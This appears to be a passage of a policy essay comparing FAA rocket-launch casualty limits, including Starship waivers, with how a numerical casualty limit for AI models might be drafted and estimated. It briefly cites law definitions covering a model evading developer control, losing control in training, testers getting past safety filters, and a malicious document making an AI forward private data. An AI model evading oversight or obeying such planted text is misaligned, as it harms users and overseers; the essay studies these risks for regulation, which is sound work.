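The figures for Flight 8 come from Astronomy's *FAA grounds SpaceX Starship after V3 debut* (2026). Before Flight 9, British officials asked the United States to change the route or take other precautions because of Britain's Caribbean territories. In the 2024 waiver, the FAA had found no foreign policy implications. ProPublica reported that the FAA's larger airspace closure could affect about 175 flights. Closing airspace in advance protected aircraft better than clearing it after an explosion, but it shifted more of the burden of testing onto airlines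 and passengers.

The FAA did not suspend the license. In February 2025 it convened a panel of experts on debris, and in May it raised the number of Starship launches allowed from Texas from 5 to 25 a year. The panel identified high risks to aviation, including overloaded controllers. The FAA halted the panel in August, saying that the agency was already carrying out most of the recommendations and needed to consult more experts.

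On January 8, 2026, the FAA issued a safety alert advising airlines to carry enough fuel for holding and to choose alternate airports in advance. The agency warned that debris may fall beyond the response areas and that launches "could significantly reduce safety". Of about 245 such alerts in two decades, it was the first about danger to aircraft from launches or reentries, according to ProPublica.

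Reporting remained a problem. The pilots' union says the FAA activated only one of four Starship response areas within the required six and a half minutes, partly because SpaceX was slow to respond. The times reported for Flight 7 (four minutes) and Flight 8 (under two minutes) are hard to reconcile with this claim. The difference may depend on when timing starts.

### Flights over land

Starship's newer routes pass over more people. Daleo reports in *FAA Greenlights New SpaceX Starship Trajectories Over U.S. Mainland* that in early 2026 the FAA found new paths over parts of Florida, Texas and California would have no significant environmental impact. SpaceX still needed a license change to use them. The FAA expects the new routes to affect more than 13,000 airline operations a year. The pilots' union had asked the FAA not to allow tests over densely populated areas until the rocket was more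 reliable.

The FAA has since licensed Starship's fourteenth test, its first orbital flight, according to Aviation Week's *FAA Clears SpaceX For Starship 14 Flight*. SpaceX launched the fifteenth on November 13, 2026, intending to return both stages to the launch site. The booster exploded on splashdown, according to Barker (2026), *SpaceX Starship blasts off from Texas as Super Heavy rocket explodes*.

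Orbital flights reintroduce the danger that the FAA praised SpaceX for avoiding in its 2024 waiver. The estimate of 40 to 50 times the limit applied to Starship "at this stage in its development", and a ship that can reliably bring itself down would rarely reenter at random. The FAA does not appear to have published a newer estimate.

The number of flights may also grow quickly. SpaceX has applied for up to 76 Starship launches a year from Florida (Bower, *Proposal*, 2026). It also wants to exceed the 25 now allowed from Texas, and the FAA has begun its review with a *Notice of Intent to Prepare a Programmatic Environmental Impact Statement* (2026). Even without the Texas increase, the two states could have 101 flights a year. If each flight reached both limits, they would cause about one casualty every 50 years, not counting random reentries.

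### What a record without casualties shows

In 2016 the FAA said US launches and reentries had a "flawless public safety record". The Air Force's 5,000 or so launches up to 2010 are too few to confirm that the risk was within the limit, but enough to rule out much higher risks.

If those launches averaged E_C expected casualties each, and casualties happened independently and one at a time, the chance of no casualties would be e^(−5,000 × E_C).

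| Average E_C per launch | Expected casualties in 5,000 launches | Chance of no casualties |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.15 | 86% |
| 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.5 | 61% |
| 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.5 | 22% |
| 6 × 10⁻⁴ | 3 | 5% |
| 1 × 10⁻³ | 5 | 0.7% |

The record is good evidence that launches did not average 1 × 10⁻³. The row for 6 × 10⁻⁴ shows the 95% upper bound from the rule of three.

Even this bound assumes that each harmful accident injures only one person. If each injured ten, launches at the limit would have such an accident only once in 100,000 flights, and the chance of a clean record would be 95%. The upper bound on expected casualties would rise to 6 × 10⁻³. The calculation also treats 5,000 launches of different rockets as alike. Most of them flew under the older limit of 30 × 10⁻⁶, so they are weak evidence about flights that use the whole of the newer limit, and weaker evidence about a new rocket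 flying over Florida.

The FAA has made the same point. When Orbital Sciences asked it to relax the limit on individual risk, the FAA refused. It answered that with only a few thousand launches, each at a risk of one in a million, a record without casualties was "the expected outcome". But in the Orion waiver, it had used a much smaller number of flights without casualties as evidence that a higher risk was safe.

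The Starship accidents don't show whether the risk estimates are accurate either. If the analysis had given Flights 7 and 8 each a 50% chance of failing and an E_C of 1 × 10⁻⁴, a failure would cause 2 × 10⁻⁴ casualties on average. If that estimate were 1,000 times too low, two failures would still have a 67% chance of hurting nobody.

Where debris lands is more informative than the absence of injuries, because each accident produces many fragments to compare with the prediction. According to a mishap report described in *Club Med, a Disney Cruise and an Exploding Starship* (Vogell and Philip, 2026), SpaceX tracked debris from Flight 7 partly with videos from cruise ships and a Club Med resort. The FAA heavily redacted the report and withheld information that would indicate where debris fell, so independent experts can't use the data to check SpaceX's model, although the agency can.

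### The pressure for speed

The government wants launches licensed faster. In August 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14335, which called for substantially more commercial launches by 2030 and directed the Department of Transportation to speed up environmental reviews and reconsider Part 450. In July 2026, the FAA proposed a faster process that would waive some requirements, according to WFTV's *FAA proposes fast tracking commercial space launch licensing process* (2026).

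The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Supercharges American Dominance in Commercial Space* announces a hiring drive for the FAA's space office ahead of the licensing overhaul planned for 2027.

The FAA could license launches faster without making them riskier, by adding staff and cutting paperwork that has little to do with danger to the public. But it also relies on its review to find errors in an operator's risk estimate, and the Orion and Falcon 9 waivers show how little time it can have for that when a flight plan changes late. The 2027 rules could also allow more risk while keeping the limit at 1 × 10⁻⁴, by changing where a flight begins and ends or what evidence an operator has to provide.

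## Writing a casualty limit for an AI deployment

An AI law would need different numbers from those used for launches. A limit of 1 × 10⁻⁴ expected deaths a year from an AI model would cap the yearly probability of an event that kills everyone on Earth at about one in 80 trillion, far smaller than anyone could verify. The launch limit on individual risk, applied to all eight billion people, would allow 8,000 expected deaths a year. A drafter first has to decide what the new numbers should cover.

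### The unit of the limit

The launch limit applies to each flight. AI developers may update a model every few weeks, keep several versions in service and use others only internally. The total harm a limit permits depends on which of these updates and versions it applies to.

The experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety code for the most advanced models said in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* that they assumed the code would apply to 5 to 15 companies. Suppose 15 developers each release four models a year and keep each in service for two years.

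| Limit of 1 × 10⁻⁴ for each | Times it applies in a year | Permitted expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| Model release | 60 | 0.006 |
| Model, per year of service | 120 | 0.012 |
| Developer, per year | 15 | 0.0015 |
| Industry, per year | 1 | 0.0001 |

A limit per release suits a licensing system because the regulator makes one decision at a clear moment. But a developer could split a major upgrade into several small releases and get a new allowance for each, much as the 2024 Starship waiver gave one flight two limits. Someone also has to decide how big a change counts as a new release. California's SB 53, a frontier AI law (text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), requires a report for each "substantially modified version" of a model. Large developers describe in their own safety frameworks how they identify such versions.

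A limit per year of service leaves less room for this. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) suggests that a 12-month period may fit the yearly business cycle, but notes that a biological weapon can take several years to develop, so the deaths could fall outside that period. A drafter could solve this by counting all deaths that result from a year of service, whenever they occur. A yearly limit also depends on the developer being able to end the service. Once a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), other people can keep running copies that the developer can't withdraw.

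A company can't get around a per-developer limit by splitting its releases or product line. It might split itself into several companies instead, so the law would have to count affiliates together, as California does when it measures a developer's revenue. A per-developer limit can also cover harm before release; *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers could lose control of a model during training.

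Only an industry-wide limit caps the total. With 15 developers, the average share would be about 7 × 10⁻⁶, and a new company could enter only if the others gave up part of theirs. The FAA's yearly cap on aircraft exposed to launch debris worked this way, and the agency dropped it after launches multiplied. A yearly limit per developer seems best for a license, as long as the regulator lowers it when the number of developers grows.

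### The harm counted

Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators may want to start with harms that are fairly easy to measure, such as deaths, without neglecting others, such as discrimination. Like the launch rules, existing AI laws count serious injuries as well as deaths.

SB 53 defines a "catastrophic risk" as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model doing at least one of three things:

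1. Giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
2. Acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
3. Evading the control of its developer or user.

The current text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which legislators rewrote in 2026, has the same definition. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) reports that this version is final and takes effect on January 1, 2027. A law with a "virtually identical" definition takes effect in Illinois on the same day, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

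These definitions specify how severe an accident must be, but not how likely. An accident with a 1% chance of killing 60 people and one with a one-in-a-million chance of killing the same number could both count as "foreseeable and material". Neither the California law nor the New York law sets a level of risk above which a developer may not release a model. Large developers choose their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. New York can fine them up to $1 million for a first failure to follow their own framework, however lax that framework is.

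An earlier draft of SB 53 set the severity figure at more than 100 people, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The definition's casualty and damage thresholds also don't match, since $1 billion in damage corresponds to 100 deaths at $10 million per death.

The harm must come from a single incident, so a model that contributed to 1,000 separate deaths would not meet the definition, although a limit on expected deaths would count them all. In this respect, the state laws resemble the FAA's rule on severe accidents more than its collective limit.

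### Users and third parties

The launch limit leaves out passengers who consent to the risk. An AI limit that left out users in the same way would exclude more than a billion people. Many of them accepted the terms of service without reading them, and some had little choice, such as employees who are required to use the model at work. Using a chatbot also does not mean consenting to the risk of dying in a pandemic that somebody else starts with the model's help.

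Counting every harm to users causes the opposite problem. If a service with a billion users contributes to one user's death a year, perhaps through bad medical advice, its expected deaths are 10,000 times the launch figure. Hardly any service of that size could comply. A regulator could raise the limit to allow such deaths, but that would also allow rare catastrophes.

A drafter can avoid both problems by classifying people separately for each harm. Someone would count as a user for harm from their own use of the model, and as a third party for harm from someone else's use. A patient whose doctor relies on the model would be a third party. The launch rules already classify people by their role in each launch. Product safety and liability law could then cover harm from a person's own use. Koessler and colleagues sketch a broader scope that includes harm to users but leaves out indirect effects,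 such as job losses caused by AI.

Users could also get a separate, looser individual limit, as neighboring workers do at a launch site. Whether to count users hardly matters for the largest catastrophes, because leaving out a billion of them would reduce the number of people at risk by only an eighth.

### Total risk and added risk

The total risk from a rocket launch equals the risk the launch adds, because there would be no debris without it, so launch regulators don't have to choose which to limit. The two are also equal for an AI system that escapes human control. But people already carry out cyberattacks and try to make biological weapons without AI, so a limit on the total risk of such attacks would hold a developer responsible for danger that existed before its model.

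For harms of this kind, Koessler and colleagues would usually limit the added risk, which AI researchers call marginal risk. They would state the limit as an absolute number rather than as a percentage increase, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks would kill far more people than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

Choosing what to compare the model with is difficult. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds that developers use very different baselines, including human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model and competitors' models. The paper warns that total risk can rise unnoticed when the baseline keeps changing.

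Suppose a rule lets each release add up to 2 × 10⁻⁶ to the yearly probability of an attack that kills 50 people, compared with the models already on the market. If 20 releases in a row each add 1 × 10⁻⁶, all of them pass, but together they raise the probability by 2 × 10⁻⁵, ten times the limit for a single release.

Comparing a model with its competitors also fails when they are equally dangerous. If 20 similar models can all help an attacker, removing any one of them would not reduce the risk, so each developer can truthfully say that its model adds none. A similar problem affects "outcome-based" thresholds, which the Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes as a promising compromise. Under these thresholds, a developer tests whether its model could "uniquely enable" a harmful scenario, which is no longer possible once a rival's model can enable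 the same scenario.

The state laws contain a better baseline, although it covers only information. They exclude the risk from information that is publicly accessible in a similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". A developer can therefore discount information that is also in a library book, but not information that is otherwise available only from a competitor's chatbot. A numerical limit could extend this baseline to every kind of help by comparing each developer's models with a world without foundation models. When several developers offer similar models, this counts the same danger more than once and makes the limit stricter than it looks, but it prevents developers from discounting a danger because their competitors' models also pose it.

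### Deaths from misuse

Rocket failures are accidents, but many of the deaths that AI laws are meant to prevent would involve a person who chose to kill. A casualty limit that left out misuse would therefore exclude most biological attacks and many cyberattacks. If the limit instead counted every death in which the killer used a model, it would include murders in which the model only gave the killer directions.

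Lawyers have several tests for cases in between. Koessler and colleagues would require at least "but-for" causation, meaning that the harm would not have happened without the model. The state laws ask whether the model "materially contributed", a test that can be met even if 20 similar models were available. An earlier version of New York's bill required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* calls a narrower standard. It might have excluded most rare catastrophes, because a rare catastrophe is seldom the probable consequence of any activity.

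A license calculation doesn't have to settle who is to blame, because it looks ahead. For each scenario, the analyst estimates the expected deaths with the model and without it, and adds up the differences:

Added deaths = Σ (P_with × N_with − P_without × N_without)

Here P is the yearly probability of the scenario and N is the average number of deaths if it happens. Suppose a kind of attack would kill 1,000 people and has a one-in-a-million chance per year without the model. If the model raises the chance to three in a million, it adds 0.002 expected deaths, 20 times the launch figure. If it also makes the attack deadlier, so that 5,000 people die, it adds 0.014, or 140 times the launch figure.

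New York's law preserves a developer's right to argue that another person "may be responsible" for the harm. This is a fair defense in court after an attack, but if developers could leave every death caused by another person out of their estimates, the limit would not cover misuse. The greater practical problem is listing the misuse scenarios. Ziosi and colleagues report that methods for anticipating misuse are immature and that most organizations don't list them systematically.

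### The launch numbers at world scale

At a launch, the individual limit of 1 × 10⁻⁶ and the collective limit of 1 × 10⁻⁴ allow the same total risk when 100 people share it equally. With eight billion people, the individual limit allows a total 80 million times higher than the collective limit does.

A drafter could also copy the reasoning behind the launch limit instead of the limit itself. The military ranges based the limit on a comparison with aircraft that, with a tenfold safety margin, allows each person a yearly risk of death of about 3 × 10⁻⁹. If everyone on Earth faced that risk, the total would be about 24 deaths a year.

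The table treats all three as yearly limits and shows how often each would allow an event of a given size if that event used up the whole limit.

| What the drafter copies | Expected deaths per year | Event that kills 50 | Event that kills 1,000 | Event that kills 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective limit | 0.0001 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ per year | 1 × 10⁻⁷ per year | 1.25 × 10⁻¹⁴ per year |
| Aircraft comparison | 24 | About once in 2 years | About once in 42 years | 3 × 10⁻⁹ per year |
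| Individual limit | 8,000 | 160 times a year | 8 times a year | 1 × 10⁻⁶ per year |

The collective limit gives a plausible figure for an event that kills 1,000 people. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which other industries' limits for such an event range from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹¹ per year. For human extinction, the same limit is too small to use, because the chance of a mistake in an analysis that produced a probability of 10⁻¹⁴ would be far higher than 10⁻¹⁴.

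The individual limit has the opposite fault. It would allow a one-in-a-million yearly chance of extinction, which some people might accept, but it would also allow an AI disaster that killed 50 people every two or three days, which hardly anyone would accept. The limit protects people well at a launch site because few of them face close to the maximum risk, but it fails when a single cause can affect everyone.

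A drafter would do better to set separate limits for different severities, as on a frequency-severity curve, because no single limit on expected deaths works across the whole range. Each limit would need its own justification. If the permitted probability fell by a factor of 100 for every tenfold increase in deaths, starting from 10⁻⁴ for one death, the limit on the probability of extinction would be about 10⁻²⁴.

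A clause that follows these choices might read:

> In any 12 months, a developer's models may not add more than A expected deaths among third parties. They may not raise the probability of an event that kills more than 50 people by more than B, or the probability of one that kills more than a million by more than C. These increases are relative to a world without foundation models.

B and C would limit catastrophes directly, so the regulator could set A high enough to allow for everyday accidents.

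### Proposals for AI risk thresholds

Koessler and colleagues describe two ways to use such a limit, which they call a risk threshold. A developer can use it directly, by estimating the risk before a release and adding safeguards until the estimate is low enough. The FAA uses its casualty limit in this way. Alternatively, a developer or regulator can use it indirectly, in three steps:

1. Define the risk threshold.
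2. Model the ways in which a system could cause harm.
3. Find the level of capability at which the risk would exceed the threshold without further safeguards.

That level becomes a capability threshold, which developers can test for more easily than they can estimate deaths. The risk threshold is still useful because it lets a regulator set equally strict capability thresholds for hacking and for biology. Setting the risk threshold in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable.

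Koessler and colleagues recommend relying mainly on the indirect use for now, because risk estimates are so unreliable. Even then, they want risk thresholds to "inform" decisions without determining them. This is sensible advice for a company, but a regulator can't enforce a limit that only informs. One of their suggestions would give the threshold some force by requiring a developer that exceeded it to notify the regulator, who could then veto the release. The Air Force's figure of 30 × 10⁻⁶ worked similarly in 1997.

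Campos and colleagues extend the indirect approach by pairing each measure of danger, such as a model's score on a test of hacking skills, with a measure of how well the safeguards work. For a given risk tolerance, a higher danger score requires a higher safeguard score. If the developer can't reach it, development has to stop. In their invented example, a model that scores 60% on the hacking benchmark Cybench needs a specified level of security to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in damage below 1%.

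They also treat the tolerance as a budget that a developer divides among capabilities. A company that wants a better coding model could allot more of its budget to cyberattack risk and less to other dangers. The FAA's combined limit for all hazards gives launch operators similar freedom.

Neither paper recommends a number, and the examples that Campos and colleagues use are much looser than the launch limit. One allows a 1% chance per year of $500 million in damage. At $10 million per death, that damage is equivalent to 50 deaths, so the example allows 0.5 expected deaths per year, which is 5,000 times the launch limit of 1 × 10⁻⁴. Another allows a 10% chance per year that a language model helps someone damage critical infrastructure. Both are illustrations, but a regulator looking for a precedent would find little else in these papers.

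Experts favor risk thresholds in general more than numerical ones. In autumn 2024, Schuett, Choi and colleagues invited 379 experts to rate statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), and 166 took part (*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, 2025).

| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| External actors should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| There should be a threshold for unacceptable risk | 1.25 |
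| Different harms should have different risk thresholds | 1.22 |
| Risk thresholds should inform deployment decisions | 1.22 |
| Thresholds should be numbers or ranges of numbers | 0.62 |
| Risk thresholds should help set capability thresholds | 0.56 |
| There should be a single threshold for unacceptable risk | −0.67 |

Almost a third of the experts neither agreed nor disagreed that thresholds should be numerical. The experts also strongly agreed that companies may downplay risks to stay under a threshold (1.44) and that reliable ways of estimating risk are lacking (1.23). The results support separate limits for different harms. They are weaker evidence on whether to have limits at all, because the survey did not ask that and, as Schuett and colleagues acknowledge, its questions may have implied that thresholds are desirable.

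The experts were more enthusiastic about using risk thresholds in deployment decisions than about using them to set capability thresholds, although Koessler and colleagues recommend the second use as the main one. Private-sector participants were especially unenthusiastic about basing capability thresholds on risk thresholds, giving the idea an average score of −0.08, compared with 0.70 from the others.

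In April 2026, Ziosi and colleagues listed defining acceptable risk from frontier AI in a way that relates meaningfully to harm as an unsolved problem. They argue that capability thresholds mostly show that harm is possible and often leave out outside factors that affect how likely it is.

### Acceptable risk in the EU Code of Practice

European rules come closer to a risk limit than the American state laws do. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers of the most advanced models to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories promise to estimate each systemic risk from a model, and to describe and justify their criteria for accepting that risk. Under Commitment 4, in the version published by the Future of Life Institute, they must also use those criteria to decide whether to go ahead with a model.

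But the Code leaves the acceptable level of risk to the developer. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, the developer must define measurable "risk tiers" in advance that refer to the model's capabilities. This prevents a company from relaxing its standard just before a release, but companies can still choose very different standards, or lax ones, at the start. If launches were licensed this way, each rocket company would pick its own casualty limit and the FAA would check its explanation.

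The Code gives the EU's AI Office unredacted access to every developer's framework. The office could compare the criteria and use the strictest workable ones as a starting point for a common limit.

### Whether benefits should count

A limit on deaths ignores the lives that AI might save. Suppose a medical model would save 1,000 people a year and be expected to cause one death a year. If a regulator refused to license it because it exceeded the limit, 999 more people would die each year.

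Koessler and colleagues accept that larger benefits can justify a higher limit. They describe how maritime regulators accounted for benefits by calculating how much benefit outweighs one death, using airline revenues as a guide. The method would work poorly for AI, because revenue may not reflect benefits such as scientific discoveries. Ziosi and colleagues write that cost-benefit analysis also works poorly when uncertainty is high or harms are hard to quantify.

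In launch licensing, the risk limit is the same whatever the payload is worth, so a satellite that will warn of hurricanes is allowed no more risk than one that will broadcast television. The FAA can consider benefits when it sets the limit for all launches and when it decides whether a waiver meets the public interest condition. Even then, the largest excess among the waivers it granted between 2013 and 2015 was about seven times the limit.

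Regulators have good reasons to keep benefits out of individual licensing decisions. The people at risk are often not the people who gain, and the company that estimates the benefits wants the license. A test that weighs benefits against risks can also be too vague to enforce. In 2018, Google promised to proceed with risky AI applications only where the benefits "substantially outweigh the risks", which Koessler and colleagues describe as a very vague threshold. Refusing a license may only delay the benefits, since the developer can add safeguards and apply again.

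This reply is weaker for AI than for rockets. Most launches can meet the limit cheaply by flying over the ocean, so the rule rarely keeps a valuable satellite from being launched. An AI developer can't move its deployment away from the public, and the medical model above would need a waiver for 10,000 times the launch figure. If a regulator had to grant waivers that large routinely, the limit wouldn't constrain deployments, so the regulator would have to consider AI's likely benefits when first setting the limit for everyday deaths.

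The limits for catastrophes should not take lives saved into account. If a regulator subtracted lives saved from expected deaths, a model that saved 100,000 people a year could carry a yearly extinction risk of up to 1 in 80,000. That calculation also ignores the future generations who would never be born.

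## Estimating the probability that an AI system causes deaths

Launch analysts estimate casualties using failure counts and debris models. AI developers have nothing comparable for the deaths that a casualty limit would be meant to prevent. Koessler and colleagues warned in 2024 that AI risk estimates were unreliable. Newer studies have made the uncertainty easier to see but have not reduced it much, and most of them measure something other than deaths.

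### Scenario models

A scenario model splits one route to harm into steps and estimates each of them separately:

1. The analyst describes the route, for example a criminal group that attacks a small company with ransomware, which locks the victim's files until it pays.
2. Experts estimate how many groups would try this without AI, how often, how likely they are to complete each step, and how much damage a successful attack does.
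3. Experts estimate the same quantities for attackers who have a particular AI model.
4. The analyst multiplies the quantities in each case and compares the results.

For cyberattacks, the multiplication is:

Expected harm per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × harm per success

The third step is the hardest, because nobody has watched many attackers use a new model. SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, uses the model's test scores instead. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot study in which cybersecurity experts answered questions about a single step of an attack, where a criminal group creates malicious software to use against a large company. Forecasters in another study had put the group's chance of success without AI at 25%.

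The experts looked at five tasks from the hacking benchmark Cybench. The fastest human teams had needed between 7 minutes and five and a half hours to solve them. For each task, the experts estimated the group's chance of success if that task was the hardest its AI model could solve. They put the chance at 30% to 35% with the models of 2024, and at 40% to 65% with a model that could solve the whole benchmark.

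That last range is wide largely because two discussion groups disagreed. For a task that took the fastest team about four hours, the three remaining experts in one group gave final estimates of 55% to 60%, and the two in the other group both gave 33%. The group with the higher estimates reasoned that many criminal gangs have little technical skill, so a capable model would help them a lot. The other group argued that benchmark tasks are isolated puzzles, while real attacks involve many connected problems. An uplift study, which compares people doing a realistic task with and without AI, might settle this disagreement, but more benchmark results would not.

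In the pilot, only seven of the 20 experts invited gave estimates for every task, the researchers excluded two for misreading the question, and each task got only 15 minutes. Agreement within a group is also weaker evidence than agreement between independent experts, because the members had heard each other's arguments. One expert's estimate for the easiest task fell from 75% to 30% after the discussion.

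Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine complete scenarios in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Nine human experts estimated the inputs for one scenario, ransomware against small businesses, a task that could require 50 separate estimates from each person. For the other eight, the researchers had a language model play five different experts. A computer then repeatedly drew a value for each input, using one expert's ranges each time, and multiplied the values to produce a spread of possible totals. Using one expert for all the inputs matters because someone who overrates AI at one step may overrate it at the others too.

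The AI models of late 2025 raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios. An AI that could solve every task in the benchmarks raised it much further. Models have improved a lot since late 2025, so those higher results are probably more relevant now. In the other two scenarios the estimated risk fell, partly because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the original estimates, which cut off the rare, very costly attacks and so lowered the average.

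The human and simulated experts agreed fairly well on probabilities, differing by under 6% on average. But the simulated experts' figures for the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage were up to 70% lower. After the figures were multiplied together, the two groups' estimates of how much AI increased the total risk sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten. The human experts also disagreed with each other most about these three quantities, and they disagreed more when the AI was more capable. One of them estimated a third as many attackers with AI as without it, apparently because they had overlooked the starting value.

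The weakest step is still inferring success in a real attack from a benchmark score. The models also assume that attackers get past all of the developer's safeguards and that defenders don't improve. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They also measure harm in dollars, so a regulator would have to measure the last factor in deaths instead.

Work on biology comes closer to a casualty estimate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025) reports experts' estimates of the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test. The difference implies at least 1,200 additional expected deaths a year, 12 million times the launch figure of 1 ×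 10⁻⁴. But the experts estimated the final probability directly rather than step by step, so it is hard to tell which assumptions produce the increase.

### Probabilistic risk assessment

Nuclear engineers use probabilistic risk assessment to estimate how often a reactor core will be damaged. They map the sequences of failures that could cause this damage, such as a pump stopping and its backup failing to start, and combine the known failure rates of the parts.

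Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, point out two obstacles to doing this for AI. A neural network can't easily be divided into parts with known failure rates, and an AI system may find ways to fail that its designers never thought of. They compare the task to modeling a control system "whose logic could spontaneously rewrite itself during operation". Their version therefore starts from the system's abilities, its knowledge, its access to tools and data, and the parts of society it could harm. For each of these, the assessors:

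1. Imagine what harm would become possible if this one feature were as strong as it could plausibly be and the others stayed the same.
2. Trace the chain of events forward from the system to the harm, and backward from the harm to the system.
3. Estimate the probability of each event given the ones before it, and combine them.
4. Place the result on a six-level scale of severity and a nine-level scale of likelihood, and record the evidence and assumptions.

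For misuse, the third step could be as simple as this:

P(harm) = P(the ability exists) × P(someone misuses it, if it exists) × P(harm follows, if someone misuses it)

Test results can support individual estimates. For example, if testers get past a safety filter 30% of the time, that is partial evidence about how often an attacker would.

The likelihood scale runs from even odds down to less than one in a trillion. Wisakanto and colleagues divide it into broad bands to avoid implying more precision than the estimates have. But if a limit falls inside a system's band, a regulator can't tell whether the system meets it. Their published examples, such as a malicious document that causes an AI system to forward private data, are illustrative, and their workbook was still in early user testing.

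The workbook would need changes before a regulator could use it for a casualty limit. It reports the highest risk level among the scenarios, while the launch limit applies to their sum. Ten scenarios with 1 × 10⁻⁵ expected deaths each would together reach the launch limit. The method also keeps the highest well-supported estimate when assessors still disagree after discussing their reasons. This guards against underestimating the risk, but the result is closer to an upper bound, while a limit on expected deaths applies to an average.

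The list of scenarios is the weakest part of the estimate, because any scenario the assessors fail to imagine counts as zero risk. Wisakanto and colleagues therefore prefer broad coverage to detailed analysis of a few threats, and they acknowledge that no current method can fully deal with dangers nobody has thought of.

### Extrapolating rare behavior

A model that refuses a dangerous request 1,000 times may still comply once in a million attempts. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) describes a way to forecast such failures from a much smaller test.

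A model can answer the same question differently each time, so each question has its own probability of producing a harmful answer, which a tester can measure by asking it many times. Most of the danger comes from the few questions with the highest probabilities, and the more questions people ask, the more dangerous the worst one is likely to be.

Extreme-value theory describes how the largest of many random values behaves. Engineers use it to estimate floods worse than any on record. Under fairly general conditions, the extremes follow one of three distributions, and Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel distribution. For each question, they calculate a score of −ln(−ln p), where p is the probability of a harmful answer. Under their assumption, the highest scores form a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of questions. They fit the line to the ten highest scores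 in the test and extend it to larger numbers of questions.

Here is an invented example.

| Number of questions | Probability of a harmful answer to the worst question | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁸ | Test |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁴ | Test |
| 10,000 | 10⁻² | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 10⁻¹ | Forecast |

The exponent in the worst question's probability of getting a harmful answer halves each time the number of questions grows tenfold. In the test, even the worst question gets a harmful answer only once in 10,000 tries, but among 100,000 questions, one probably gets a harmful answer about one time in ten.

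Jones and colleagues tried the method on questions designed to elicit instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 questions to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% were. The average error was still a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by far more. About a third were too low, which is more dangerous than being too high. Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because that takes less work than checking many answers for useful instructions.

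The method assumes that people will ask the same kinds of questions after release as in the test. Attackers who change their approach after failing break that assumption. The largest deployments in the study were also only 1,000 times the size of the test, while popular models answer billions of questions a day.

Small changes in a prompt's wording can greatly change the probability of a harmful answer. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, asked Phi-4, a small open-weight model, how best to spread xenophobic attitudes. The probability of a harmful answer was about one in a million, but it was 19% for one of 25 rewordings with nearly the same meaning. Testing a single wording is therefore a poor guide to how a model will behave in use.

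Their study also measures such probabilities by importance sampling, which matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. They alter a copy of the model so that it gives harmful answers more often, collect answers from the copy, and correct for the difference. If the copy gives a certain answer 1,000 times as often as the original does, each occurrence counts as one thousandth. However, the technique requires access to the model's weights, and another AI has to judge which answers are harmful.

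Even a perfect forecast of this kind would give only the rate of harmful answers. At a million questions a day and a one-in-a-million failure rate, a model gives one harmful answer a day on average. Estimating deaths also requires estimating how many of those answers reach a person who wants to kill, and how many of those people succeed. Similarly, a launch analyst who knows how often a rocket fails also needs to know where people live to estimate deaths.

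### Incident records

Incident databases collect reports of harm that AI has already caused. They are most useful for harms that happen often enough to count, such as fraud, but they can also help check other estimates. One expert in the malware pilot reasoned that if a certain level of AI skill gave criminals substantial help, its effects should already be visible.

Even records of ordinary cyberattacks have large gaps. Murray and colleagues note that attackers seldom reveal their failures, that companies hide attacks to protect their reputations, and that undetected attacks go unreported. Without a count of failed attempts, an analyst can't calculate a success rate. The figures also go out of date quickly, since ransom payments can change sharply from year to year.

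When a harm has never occurred, the record gives only an upper bound on its rate. Suppose that in the four years since ChatGPT's release no AI model has contributed to an attack that killed 50 people. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the rate of such attacks is 3 ÷ 4, or 0.75 a year. That is far above the rate of about two in a million a year that the launch limit would allow if it were applied to AI. The early years are also weak evidence of the present danger, because the models of 2022 were far less capable than today's.

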